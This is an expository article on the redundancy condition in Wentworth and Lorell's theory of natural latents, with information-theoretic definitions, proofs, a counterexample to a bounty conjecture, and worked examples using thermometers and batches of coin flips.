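# The redundancy condition for natural latents and measures of redundant information

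## What it means to recover a hidden variable from any one observation

A natural latent is a hidden variable that explains why several observed variables are correlated, and whose value an observer can work out from any one of them alone. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any one chunk of the gas gives very nearly the same temperature as measuring any other. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk is almost useless for predicting the motion in a distant chunk. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish on the forum LessWrong, developed the idea to determine when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's, if both predict the same observations but explain them in quite different internal terms. The agents might be a human and an AI system, or a physicist with an old theory and a physicist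 with a new one.

The redundancy condition is the part of the definition that requires the hidden variable to be recoverable from any one observation. The exact condition is simple, but real data hardly ever satisfy it, and the two common ways to measure how far a variable falls short can differ by any amount. Information theorists have also built measures of redundant information, chiefly within the partial information decomposition, which splits the information several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Those measures quantify something related, but their results do not always match the redundancy condition or each other.

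### Uncertainty in bits

Five quantities from information theory do all the work. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a constant has 0 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once an observer has seen X:

H(Y|X) = Σ P(x,y) log₂(1/P(y|x))

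Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a witness's record of the result, which is wrong one time in ten. Then H(Y|X) is 0.47 bits. In general, H(Y|X) is zero exactly when X determines Y, as it would if the witness never made a mistake.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that X brings about:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The careless witness's note carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries the same amount about the note.

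Conditional mutual information is the same drop for an observer who already has a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

If two witnesses X and Y both correctly record the same fair coin toss Z, their notes share 1 bit of information. Conditional on Z, the notes share 0 bits, because someone who already knows the result learns nothing from either note.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same variable:

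D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. Someone who believes that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten would use an average of 0.74 extra bits per toss to record the results. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

### The exact condition

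The observables X_1, ..., X_n are the variables an agent sees, and X stands for all of them together. Their joint distribution P(X) is known from the start. A latent Λ is any further variable, defined by its distribution given the observables, P(Λ|X). Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains that any such conditional distribution defines a latent, though people tend to picture a latent as the hidden cause of what they see. For example, a copy of X_1 is a latent, and so is a coin toss independent of X.

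Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ a redund when there are functions f_1, ..., f_n such that

Λ = f_i(X_i) for every i.

Their example is a picture of a bike, cut into small patches. The observables are the pixel values in each patch, and the latent is the bike's colour. The function that recovers the colour can differ from patch to patch, since the frame looks different in shadow and in sunlight, but every function must give the same colour. If even one patch shows only the wall behind the bike, the condition fails, however many others show the frame.

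This is a strong demand on the data, and not only on Λ. With two observables the condition implies that f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint between two things that an agent observes separately. Picture the joint probabilities as a table with the values of X_1 down the side and those of X_2 along the top. An informative redund exists only if someone can reorder the rows and columns so that all the non-zero entries fall into two or more separate blocks, with zeros everywhere else. The label of the block is then the redund, since a row or a column alone is enough to identify it. If every combination of values has some positive probability, however small, there is only one block and no informative exact redund. (A constant still passes, because there is nothing to recover.)

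Claude Shannon's older use of "redundancy" in information theory refers to the part of a message's length that a better code would save. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a clerk who records each toss with one binary digit uses 1 digit for an average of 0.47 bits of information, and the other 0.53 is redundancy in Shannon's sense. Wentworth and Lorell use the word for the same information appearing in several places, rather than for excess length within one message. When two careful witnesses each record the same fair toss, a better code couldn't shorten either record, yet the outcome of the toss is a perfect redund over the two.

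### Mediation, and why recovery matters

Mediation, the other half of the definition, requires the observables to be independent given Λ, so that P(X|Λ) = ∏_i P(X_i|Λ). The mediation error is the KL divergence D_KL(P(X,Λ) || P(Λ) ∏_i P(X_i|Λ)), which equals I(X_1;X_2|Λ) for two observables.

A latent that satisfies mediation is a mediator, and one that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post that reworks the theory without diagrams, describes a mediator as holding essentially all the information that the observables have in common, and a redund as holding essentially nothing except information they have in common. The temperature of the gas is both. The full microscopic state of one chunk is a mediator but far from a redund. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is very nearly a redund but a poor mediator.

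Wentworth and Lorell's "Mediator Determines Redund" theorem connects the two conditions. In the exact case, let Λ be any mediator between X_1 and X_2, and let Λ′ be any redund over them. Given Λ, X_1 and X_2 are independent, but f_1(X_1) and f_2(X_2) always agree because both equal Λ′. Two independent variables can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which means that Λ determines Λ′. In the approximate case, the entropy of Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

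The converse of the theorem also holds, and this is the best argument for having a redundancy condition. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X_1, which is trivially a mediator because fixing X_1 leaves nothing for X_2 to be correlated with. So Alice's latent must be a function of X_1. Bob could also use X_2, so her latent must be a function of X_2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The condition therefore follows from wanting a guarantee of translation, without assuming that good concepts are the ones that show up everywhere.

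The guarantee requires that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions about the observables and on how to divide the world into X_1 and X_2, and that Bob's latent is a mediator.

### Allowing for error: the deterministic form

Two chunks of gas never yield precisely the same temperature, so the exact condition needs some slack. Wentworth and Lorell relax it to

H(Λ|X_i) ≤ ε for every i.

This quantity is the deterministic redundancy error. It follows from a general rule for measuring how badly a distribution fits a diagram, and a small change to the derivation produces the rival measure.

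The diagrams are Bayes nets, whose arrows show how to factor the variables' joint distribution. Each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows into it. People usually use such a diagram to build a distribution, but Wentworth and Lorell use it to describe a distribution they already have, as *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* explains. The error of a diagram is D(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution and Q is the product of the diagram's factors.

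For recovery from a single observable the diagram is Λ ← X_i → Λ, with the latent in it twice. Treat the two copies as separate variables Λ and Λ′ that happen always to be equal. Writing x for a value of X_i, the true joint distribution is P(x,λ)δ(λ,λ′), where δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The diagram's version is P(x)P(λ|x)P(λ′|x), which draws each copy separately once x is fixed. If X_i leaves any doubt about the latent, the separate draws will sometimes disagree, and the divergence picks this up:

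D = Σ P(x,λ)δ(λ,λ′) log₂( P(x,λ)δ(λ,λ′) / (P(x)P(λ|x)P(λ′|x)) )

Every term in which λ and λ′ differ has probability zero and drops out. Putting λ in place of λ′ in the rest gives

D = Σ P(x,λ) log₂( P(x,λ) / (P(x)P(λ|x)P(λ|x)) )

Since P(x)P(λ|x) is just P(x,λ), it cancels against the numerator:

D = Σ P(x,λ) log₂( 1/P(λ|x) ) = H(Λ|X_i)

The error is the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ after seeing X_i. When it is zero, X_i determines Λ, and the condition holds exactly.

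If the conditional entropy of Λ given X_i is low, some function of X_i equals Λ with high probability. The 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which introduced this form, leaves open in a footnote whether this is true. For a given x, let p be the probability of the most likely value of Λ, so that guessing this value is wrong with probability 1 − p. The entropy of Λ given that x is at least log₂(1/p), which is at least 1.44(1 − p). Averaging over x, the best guess is wrong with probability at most about 0.7ε. With an error of 0.1 bits, the best guess from a single observable is therefore right at least 93% of the time.

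The same quantity can be written H(Λ) − I(Λ;X_i), the latent's entropy minus the information X_i gives about it. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* adds this up over all n observables, so the total redundancy error is nH(Λ) − Σ I(Λ;X_i). For latents of a fixed entropy, minimizing the total error therefore means maximizing the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable. If the entropy isn't fixed, the error can easily be reduced by choosing a latent with less entropy.

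### The stochastic form, and the gap between the two

The older measure starts from a different diagram, in which an arrow runs from the other observables to X_i and another from X_i to Λ. The latent appears only once. Anyone who has seen X_i should learn nothing more about Λ from the other observables, although X_i need not settle what Λ is. Wentworth and Lorell's *USD500 Bounty Problem* (2025) sets this stochastic form beside the deterministic one. The factored distribution is P(X)P(Λ|X_i), and with x now standing for the values of all the observables and x_i for the value of one, the divergence is

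D(P(X,Λ)‖P(X)P(Λ|X_i)) = Σ P(x,λ) log₂( P(λ|x)/P(λ|x_i) ) = H(Λ|X_i) − H(Λ|X)

The right-hand side is the drop in uncertainty about Λ when an observer who knows X_i then sees the other observables. By the definition above, this is I(Λ; other observables | X_i). The stochastic redundancy condition requires it to be at most ε for every i. With two observables and ε = 0, the condition becomes I(Λ;X_2|X_1) = 0 and I(Λ;X_1|X_2) = 0. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that information theorists had long known these constraints as the double Markov conditions.

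Moving one term across gives the relation between the two errors:

H(Λ|X_i) = I(Λ; other observables | X_i) + H(Λ|X)

The deterministic error equals the stochastic error plus H(Λ|X), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once all the data is known. This term is the same for every i. It is never negative, so a latent that passes the deterministic test at some ε also passes the stochastic test at the same ε. If Λ is a function of the data, H(Λ|X) is zero and the two errors are equal.

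A small version of the bike example shows how they differ. The bike is red or blue with equal probability and has two patches. Each patch shows the colour and is also either glossy or matt, with equal probability and independently of the other patch. The table gives the larger of the two patches' errors.

| Latent | Uncertainty left after both patches | Deterministic error | Stochastic error |
|---|---|---|---|
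| The colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The colour, plus whether the first patch is glossy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The colour, plus an unrelated fair coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The colour as a witness reports it, wrong one time in ten | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

Both measures give a nonzero error for the latent that includes the gloss of the first patch, because the second patch contains no information about it. Only the deterministic measure gives a nonzero error for the latent that includes the coin toss. The stochastic error is zero because the two patches together contain no more information about the toss than either does alone, which is none. Adding a million tosses to the latent would leave the stochastic error at zero but raise the deterministic error to a million bits. The bad witness is a subtler example of the same problem, because the noise is mixed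 into the colour instead of being a separate part of the latent.

The stochastic form ignores noise that has no bearing on the observables, so it covers more latents than the deterministic form, but it guarantees less. Two stochastic natural latents must carry the same information about X, but each may have its own private noise, and then neither is a function of the other. Two deterministic natural latents determine each other, exactly or to within a bounded error. In the March 2025 draft of their paper, which still used the stochastic form, Wentworth and Lorell also had to assume that Alice's latent and Bob's are independent given X, so that the private noise in one could not depend on the private noise in the other. The deterministic version of the theorem does not need this assumption.

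That trade-off explains most of the condition's history. Wentworth and Lorell started with the stochastic form in their December 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math*. For more than two observables, they required only that the latent be recoverable from all but one of them. In June 2024 they strengthened this to recovery from any single one, and in July they introduced the entropy version. The March 2025 draft returned to the all-but-one requirement, so the bike's colour counted as a redund because a viewer can still see it with any one pixel hidden. In the final paper of September 2025, each small patch has to reveal the colour by itself. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they explain that they had long found the deterministic story cleaner, and that they switched once they believed they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic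 one does too. An update to the same post reports that the proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's theorems concern deterministic latents and don't depend on that proof, but nobody knew how much generality the switch had lost until Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gave a computer-checked proof for two observables, with the total error growing by at most a constant factor.

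## A constant, and other answers that pass too easily

Let Λ be the number 7, regardless of the observables. Each f_i can be the constant function 7, so Λ = f_i(X_i) for every i, and Λ is an exact redund over any observables with any distribution. Conditioning can't raise entropy, so 0 ≤ H(Λ|X_i) ≤ H(Λ) = 0. The stochastic error is also zero, because the other observables can't provide any information about a constant.

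The constant is the extreme case of something more general. If Λ is a redund and g is any function, then g(Λ) = g(f_i(X_i)) for every i, so g(Λ) is a redund too. Anyone who can work out the temperature of a gas from one chunk can also work out whether it is above 50°C. The same holds when there is some error:

H(Λ|X_i) = H(g(Λ)|X_i) + H(Λ|g(Λ),X_i) ≥ H(g(Λ)|X_i)

The uncertainty about Λ is the uncertainty about g(Λ) plus the uncertainty that remains once g(Λ) is known, which is never negative. Discarding detail from Λ therefore never raises the redundancy error. Someone who cared only about that error could round the temperature to the nearest degree, then to the nearest ten, and so on until only a constant was left.

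The constant explains none of the dependence among the observables. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* notes that the constant's mediation error is the total correlation of the observables, D(P(X)‖∏P(X_i)). With two observables, this is their mutual information, I(X_1;X_2).

### Rare events

If the condition allows an error of up to ε, non-constant latents can also pass trivially. Since H(Λ|X_i) ≤ H(Λ), every latent with entropy at most ε satisfies the condition, even if it is independent of the observables.

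Suppose two thermometers sit in the same gas, and each shows only whether the temperature is above 50°C. The gas is above 50°C half the time, and each thermometer is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the other. Let Λ be the truth about whether the gas is above 50°C. Λ has an entropy of 1 bit, and a single thermometer leaves an error of

H(Λ|X_i) = 0.001 log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0114 bits

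Now let Λ instead be whether a particular ticket wins an unrelated lottery, which happens once in ten thousand times. The thermometers carry no information about the lottery, so the error is just the entropy of the result:

H(Λ|X_i) = H(Λ) = 0.0015 bits

The lottery result has about an eighth of the temperature's error. At a tolerance of 0.005 bits, the condition accepts the lottery result and rejects the temperature. Someone who looks at a thermometer and says that the ticket lost will be right 9,999 times in 10,000. The thermometer contributes nothing to that accuracy, but H(Λ|X_i) is low anyway because it does not measure whether X_i helped.

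An obvious repair is to look at proportions. In the comments on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a post in which Wentworth and Lorell offer money for a theorem about redunds, one reader suggested judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. The reader's formula for the shared part is

H(Λ) − H(Λ|X) − max_i I(Λ; other observables | X_i)

This equals the smallest of the I(Λ;X_i), by the relation between the two redundancy errors. The shared fraction is then 0.989 for the temperature and 0 for the lottery, as it should be. For a constant it is 0/0, so constants have to be handled separately.

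### Mediation alone is just as easy

Let Λ be X itself, the record of everything observed. Given Λ, every observable is fixed, so the observables are trivially independent. With two observables, X_1 alone is enough, and with n observables, any n − 1 of them are. A mediator can also include any amount of irrelevant information. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the temperature and pressure of a gas mediate between two chunks of it, then so do the temperature, the pressure and the outcome of an unrelated die roll.

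Although every coarser version of a redund is also a redund, a more detailed version of a mediator can fail to be a mediator. For two independent fair coin tosses, X_1 and X_2, a constant is a mediator with zero error. If the constant is replaced with a variable that records whether the tosses match, either toss determines the other given that variable, and the mediation error rises to 1 bit. Adding X_1 to the latent brings the error back to 0.

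Still, the two conditions push in opposite directions, and the theorem that a mediator determines a redund makes this precise.

### Proof that a mediator determines a redund

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between X_1 and X_2 that any information found at both ends must have passed through.

For the algebra, let M be a latent with mediation error I(X_1;X_2|M) ≤ ε_med, and let R be a latent with H(R|X_1) ≤ ε_red and H(R|X_2) ≤ ε_red. First split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that X_1 removes and the part that it doesn't:

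H(R|M) = I(R;X_1|M) + H(R|X_1,M) ≤ I(R;X_1|M) + ε_red

The inequality holds because someone who knows both X_1 and M can't be more uncertain about R than someone who knows only X_1.

That leaves I(R;X_1|M). The pair (X_2,R) tells at least as much about X_1 as R does by itself, and the chain rule for mutual information splits what the pair tells into two terms:

I(R;X_1|M) ≤ I(X_2,R;X_1|M) = I(X_1;X_2|M) + I(R;X_1|X_2,M)

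The term I(X_1;X_2|M) is the mediation error. The other term is at most H(R|X_2,M), since nobody can learn more about R than there is left to know, and H(R|X_2,M) is at most ε_red. So I(R;X_1|M) ≤ ε_med + ε_red, and therefore

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The proof doesn't assume that M or R is a function of the data, or that they are independent of each other given the data. If there are more than two observables, the proof can use any two of them, because the mediation error for a pair is never larger than the error for the whole set.

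Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. Their Dangly Bit Lemma lets them attach a copy of R to X_i in any diagram, which adds H(R|X_i) to the error bound. They attach one copy to X_1 and another to X_2 in the diagram for mediation, then remove the observables, which leaves R ← M → R. The 2 in the bound comes from the two copies.

We can check the theorem's bound on the thermometer example. Let M be the truth about whether the gas is above 50°C, which is an exact mediator, and let R be the first thermometer's reading. Then H(R|X_1) is 0, and H(R|X_2) is 0.0208 bits because the thermometers disagree about one time in 500. If we keep the two redundancy errors separate, the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.0208 bits on H(R|M), and the true value is 0.0114 bits.

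Something useful also comes from putting a constant in the place of M. The mediation error becomes I(X_1;X_2), and H(R|M) becomes H(R), so

H(R) ≤ I(X_1;X_2) + H(R|X_1) + H(R|X_2)

This means a redund's entropy can't exceed the information the observables share, I(X_1;X_2), plus the redund's own errors. The first thermometer's display reaches this limit, since 1 = 0.9792 + 0 + 0.0208. An exact mediator instead has entropy of at least I(X_1;X_2), because X_2 can't contain more information about X_1 than the mediator does.

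### Largest, smallest and unique

A natural latent N is both a mediator and a redund. Because N is a redund, every mediator determines it, so N is the smallest mediator. Because N is also a mediator, it determines every redund, so it is the largest redund. If N′ is another natural latent, N and N′ determine each other, so they are the same variable with different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. When the conditions hold only approximately, H(N|N′) is at most the mediation error of N′ plus twice the redundancy error of N, and the same bound holds with N and N′ swapped.

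In the gas, for instance, the detailed motion of all the molecules between two distant chunks is a mediator, so it must very nearly determine the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell think this may help explain why different minds end up with the same concepts. A system that predicts some observables from others, and must pass the information through a narrow channel, benefits from using the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail benefits from tracking the largest redund. If a natural latent exists, the smallest mediator and the largest redund are the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an intuition and haven't proved it for any particular kind of system.

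But the largest redund and the smallest mediator are often different variables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the flips match two times in three, but all four combinations are possible, so the only exact redund is a constant. The flips share 0.08 bits of information. The bias accounts for all of it and the constant for none, but one flip gives very little information about the bias.

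According to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, adding information to a latent with less entropy than the largest exact redund can reduce its mediation error without increasing its redundancy error. Removing information from a latent with more entropy than the smallest exact mediator can reduce its redundancy error without increasing its mediation error. Reducing one error has to increase the other only when the latent's entropy is between those two values. An exact natural latent exists when the two values are equal.

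### What a guarantee of translation requires

The argument that redundancy is necessary also holds in the approximate case. If Alice wants H(Λ|Λ_B) ≤ ε for every mediator Λ_B that Bob might use, then setting Λ_B = X_1 and Λ_B = X_2 gives H(Λ|X_1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X_2) ≤ ε, which is the redundancy condition with the same ε.

But the constant satisfies this demand too. If Alice's latent is the number 7, she can translate it into Bob's terms, whatever they are. So wanting a guarantee can't be the only reason to choose natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume at the start that Alice's latent is a mediator, because they think a model should explain how its observables interact. Redundancy then follows from the guarantee, but mediation has to be assumed separately.

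The argument also proves less when there are three or more observables. Bob can't use X_1 alone as his mediator, because X_2 and X_3 may still be correlated once X_1 is fixed. He can use all but one of the observables, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from any such set. This is the weaker requirement in Wentworth and Lorell's original version of the theory. Their later proof that redundancy is necessary is for two observables. If a picture has hundreds of patches, this argument doesn't show that each patch must reveal the colour of the bike by itself.

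### Asking for the largest redund

Another way to exclude the constant is to drop the mediation condition and take the largest redund. Some partial information decomposition measures do a version of this, and the entropy of the largest exact redund is the Gács–Körner common information.

Exact redunds pose no difficulty, because a redund with the most entropy determines all the others. If R = f_i(X_i) and S = g_i(X_i) for every i, then each observable determines the pair (R,S), so the pair is a redund. Now let Z be a redund with the most entropy, and let Y be any other. The pair (Z,Y) is also a redund, so its entropy, H(Z) + H(Y|Z), can't exceed H(Z). H(Y|Z) must therefore be zero, which means Z determines Y. For two observables, Z is the label of the block in the table of joint probabilities.

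But noisy data usually have only one block, so the largest exact redund is again the constant. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds the same for two imperfectly correlated Gaussian readings, where any latent with zero stochastic error is independent of both. Getting anything useful from such data requires a largest *approximate* redund.

Approximate redunds don't combine so neatly, because their errors add:

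H(R,S|X_i) ≤ H(R|X_i) + H(S|X_i)

If two redunds each have an error of ε, the pair can have an error of up to 2ε, and a collection of a hundred such redunds can have an error of up to 100ε. The collection of all approximate redunds may therefore not be even approximately a redund.

In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any two observables have a latent Ω with three properties, and offered $500 for a proof. Ω must be an approximate redund, it must be nearly a function of the data, and it must contain nearly all the information about the data that is in any other approximate redund Γ, so that I(X;Γ|Ω) is small. They wanted each error on Ω to be at most a small multiple of the error allowed on Γ, such as two or three times. A proof would have settled whether deterministic natural latents exist whenever stochastic ones do, and they expected it to make natural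 latents easier to compute.

A reader replied with a sketch of a counterexample. Let X_1 be a fair bit, and let X_2 be a copy of it that is wrong with probability p. Then X_1, used as a latent, is a redund with error h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Now let each observable be a string of n bits, with every bit of the second string copied in this way from the first. Each bit of the first string is a separate redund with error of only h(p). A largest redund would have to contain nearly all the information in each of these n redunds, so its error should grow in proportion to n.

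The reader didn't prove that no better choice of Ω could keep what the two strings share and drop the rest, but the proof is fairly simple. The n pairs of bits are independent of one another, so by the chain rule, the total stochastic error of Ω over the strings is at least the sum of its errors over the separate pairs. For a single pair, all four combinations have positive probability, so a latent with no error would be independent of the pair. A latent that leaves at most half a bit of uncertainty about the first bit is far from independent, so its error on the pair is at least some positive minimum that depends only on p. With n pairs, the total error is at least n times that minimum. Whatever multiple of h(p) the conjecture allows, we can choose p small enough that this multiple is below half a bit, and then choose n large enough that the total error exceeds the multiple. The conjecture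 is therefore false as Wentworth and Lorell stated it.

A weaker version could still be true, and the same reader suggested two. The first lets the allowed error grow with the amount of shared information. The whole first string shares the same fraction of its information, 1 − h(p), as any one of its bits, so by that measure it is just as good a redund. The second restricts the claim to observables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which might include most data from the physical world. The reader gave no proof of either version.

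### When the constant is the right answer

If the observables are independent, a latent has no dependence between them to explain. A constant then satisfies both mediation and redundancy exactly, so it is a natural latent, and by uniqueness it is the only deterministic one. The upper bound on a redund's entropy becomes H(R) ≤ H(R|X_1) + H(R|X_2), so an approximate redund has at most as much entropy as the sum of its two errors. The lottery result is a typical example.

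The constant can also be the best choice when the observables are slightly dependent. In a comment under Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, the AI model Claude Opus 5 works out the errors for a fair bit X_1 and a copy X_2 that is wrong with probability q. The constant has a mediation error of 1 − h(q) and no redundancy error. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least h(q), and X_1 achieves this minimum with no mediation error. If all the errors count equally, the constant is therefore the better latent when h(q) exceeds half a bit, which first happens at q ≈ 0.11. At q = 0.1, the total error is 0.47 bits for X_1 and 0.53 for the constant; at q = 0.125, it is 0.54 for X_1 and 0.46 for the constant.

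## Two batches of coin flips: the median is nearly recoverable, the exact bias is not

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error for one noisy example. Carol has a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. X_1 is the first batch of flips, X_2 is the second, and the latent is the median of the first batch. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the median is the majority result. (Their script treats a 500–500 tie as heads.)

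Every pair of sequences is possible, so the median is at best an approximate redund. Its error given the first batch is zero because Carol computed it from those flips, which leaves only the error given the second batch to find.

### The median's error

Only the number of heads in each batch matters. Call these numbers N_1 and N_2, and let n be 1,000. Before anyone looks, every value of N_2 from 0 to n is equally likely. Once N_2 is known, the probability of each value of N_1 is

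P(N_1|N_2) = (n+1)/(2n+1) × C(n,N_1) C(n,N_2) / C(2n,N_1+N_2)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For each N_2, adding this up over every N_1 below 500 gives the probability that the first median was tails. That probability has an entropy, and the average of the entropy over all 1,001 values of N_2 is the redundancy error. It comes to 0.058 bits.

The second batch usually leaves almost no uncertainty about the first batch's median. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first median is almost certainly heads too, with less than 0.001 bits of entropy remaining. The remaining entropy is about 0.09 bits at 550 heads, 0.63 at 522, and 1 bit at 500. Counts between 450 and 550 are a tenth of the possibilities but account for about 97% of the error.

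Wentworth and Lorell check the figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in either direction. So the median should be uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of 0.06. If the uncertainty there is about 1 bit, the error should be about 0.06 bits. The agreement is partly luck, because two simplifications roughly cancel. The estimate uses 0.03 although the standard deviation near one half is closer to 0.016, and it assumes the uncertainty stops abruptly at that distance although it fades gradually.

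The median has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, and the second batch supplies 0.94 bits of it. The median therefore passes the condition because the second batch nearly determines it, whereas the lottery result passed only because it had so little entropy. The two batches have different medians in about 1.8% of runs. Someone who saw only the second median would have 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the first. They would have less if they saw the whole second batch, because they could see from a close count when the two medians might differ.

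The bias is an exact mediator, since the flips are independent once it is fixed. The theorem that a mediator determines a redund limits the median's entropy given the bias to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because one of them is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave that step as an exercise. The true value is about 0.041 bits. It is lower than 0.058 because predicting the median from the bias involves chance in the first batch only, while predicting it from the second batch involves chance in both.

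But the median is a poor explanation of why the batches resemble each other. The batches share 3.88 bits of information, and 2.94 of those bits remain once the median is known. A batch with 510 heads and a batch with 900 have the same median, but they lead to very different predictions about the next thousand flips.

### The half bit that more flips can't remove

The bias explains all of the dependence, so it is the obvious candidate for a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls because each batch gives about the same estimate of it. The estimates do agree closely, but the redundancy error, which is measured in bits, never becomes small.

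Suppose the first 1,000 flips include 600 heads. The posterior distribution of the bias is then close to a normal distribution centred on 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.0155. A second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance and brings the standard deviation down to about 0.011. For a normal distribution with variance v, the entropy formula for continuous variables gives ½ log₂(2πe v), so the second batch contributes

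I(Λ;X_2|X_1) ≈ ½ log₂(2πe v) − ½ log₂(2πe v/2) = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

The variance cancels because halving it always provides half a bit of information about the bias, whatever its starting value. Someone with a million flips has a far better estimate than someone with a thousand, but another million flips would still halve the variance and provide the same half bit.

Adding up the information from each flip gives the same result. According to *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026), after t flips with a uniform prior, the next flip provides about 1/(2(t + 2)) nats of information about the bias, as long as heads and tails have both come up often enough. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The 1,001st flip provides about 0.0007 bits, and the 2,000th provides half as much. Together, these thousand flips provide 0.35 nats, or half a bit. The total is about the same for bigger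 batches, because each flip provides less information but there are proportionally more flips.

The exact distributions are known for the coin, so the normal approximation isn't needed. The table gives the exact remainder for the bias next to the median's error.

| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share | Median's error given the second batch | What the second batch adds about the bias |
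|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.489 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.88 bits | 0.058 bits | 0.499 bits |
| 10,000 | 5.54 bits | 0.018 bits | 0.500 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.500 bits |

The median's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because the range of biases that leave it in doubt gets narrower. The remainder for the bias rises slightly, towards half a bit, but falls as a fraction of the information the batches share, from about a fifth at 100 flips to an eighteenth at a million. Whether the bias counts as a good latent therefore depends on whether the tolerance is a fixed number of bits or a fraction of the shared information.

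The growth in shared information follows a general pattern. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied how much the past of a series of observations reveals about its future. When the observer is learning a model with finitely many parameters, this information grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the coefficient is proportional to the number of parameters. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* gives the leading term as (K/2) log N for K parameters and N observations. The remainder also depends on the number of parameters. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, since the sixth follows from the rest, and a second batch of rolls halves the variance in each of five directions. The remainder for the full bias of a die is therefore about 2.5 bits, five times that of a coin.

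*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* also finds a half-bit remainder for the simplest exact mediator between two nearly identical Gaussian readings, so the remainder isn't specific to coins and dice.

### Why the entropy version needs rounding

The half bit is the stochastic error. The deterministic error, H(Λ|X_i), is infinite for the exact bias, however many flips Carol makes. This is because the bias has infinitely many binary digits. A thousand flips determine the first few fairly well, but each of the rest adds nearly 1 bit to the error.

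The continuous entropy formula doesn't solve this problem, because the entropy of a single distribution depends on the units. The half bit didn't depend on them because it was a difference between two entropies. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the posterior has a continuous entropy of −3.97 bits if the bias is a fraction and +2.68 bits if it is a percentage. Neither is the number of bits still needed to specify the bias, and an entropy of zero no longer means that the flips determine it.

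So the latent has to be a rounded bias. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* allows for this in its own example, where each of two batches of 1,000 die rolls approximately determines the bias only "to reasonable precision". The errors depend a good deal on the precision chosen. For Carol's coin, suppose the latent keeps only the first few binary digits of the bias. One digit records which half of the range from 0 to 1 the bias is in, two digits record which quarter, and so on. With 1,000 flips in each batch, the errors are approximately as follows.

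| Binary digits kept | Deterministic redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| None (a constant) | 0 bits | 3.88 bits |
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 2.94 bits |
| 2 | 0.11 bits | 2.03 bits |
| 3 | 0.25 bits | 1.20 bits |
| 4 | 0.51 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 5 | 1.00 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 6 | 1.76 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 5.62 bits | below 0.001 bits |
| All of them | infinite | 0 bits |

The first digit is nearly the same latent as the median and has nearly the same faults. Each further digit explains more of the dependence between the batches, but it also adds boundaries between intervals, and Carol can't be sure which side of a boundary the bias is on when it is close to one. With four digits, the intervals are 0.0625 wide, about four standard deviations of the estimate when the bias is near one half. As more digits are added, the intervals become narrower than the uncertainty in the estimate,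 so the extra digits are mostly noise to anyone with a single batch. By the tenth, each new digit raises the redundancy error by almost a bit while explaining almost no more of the dependence.

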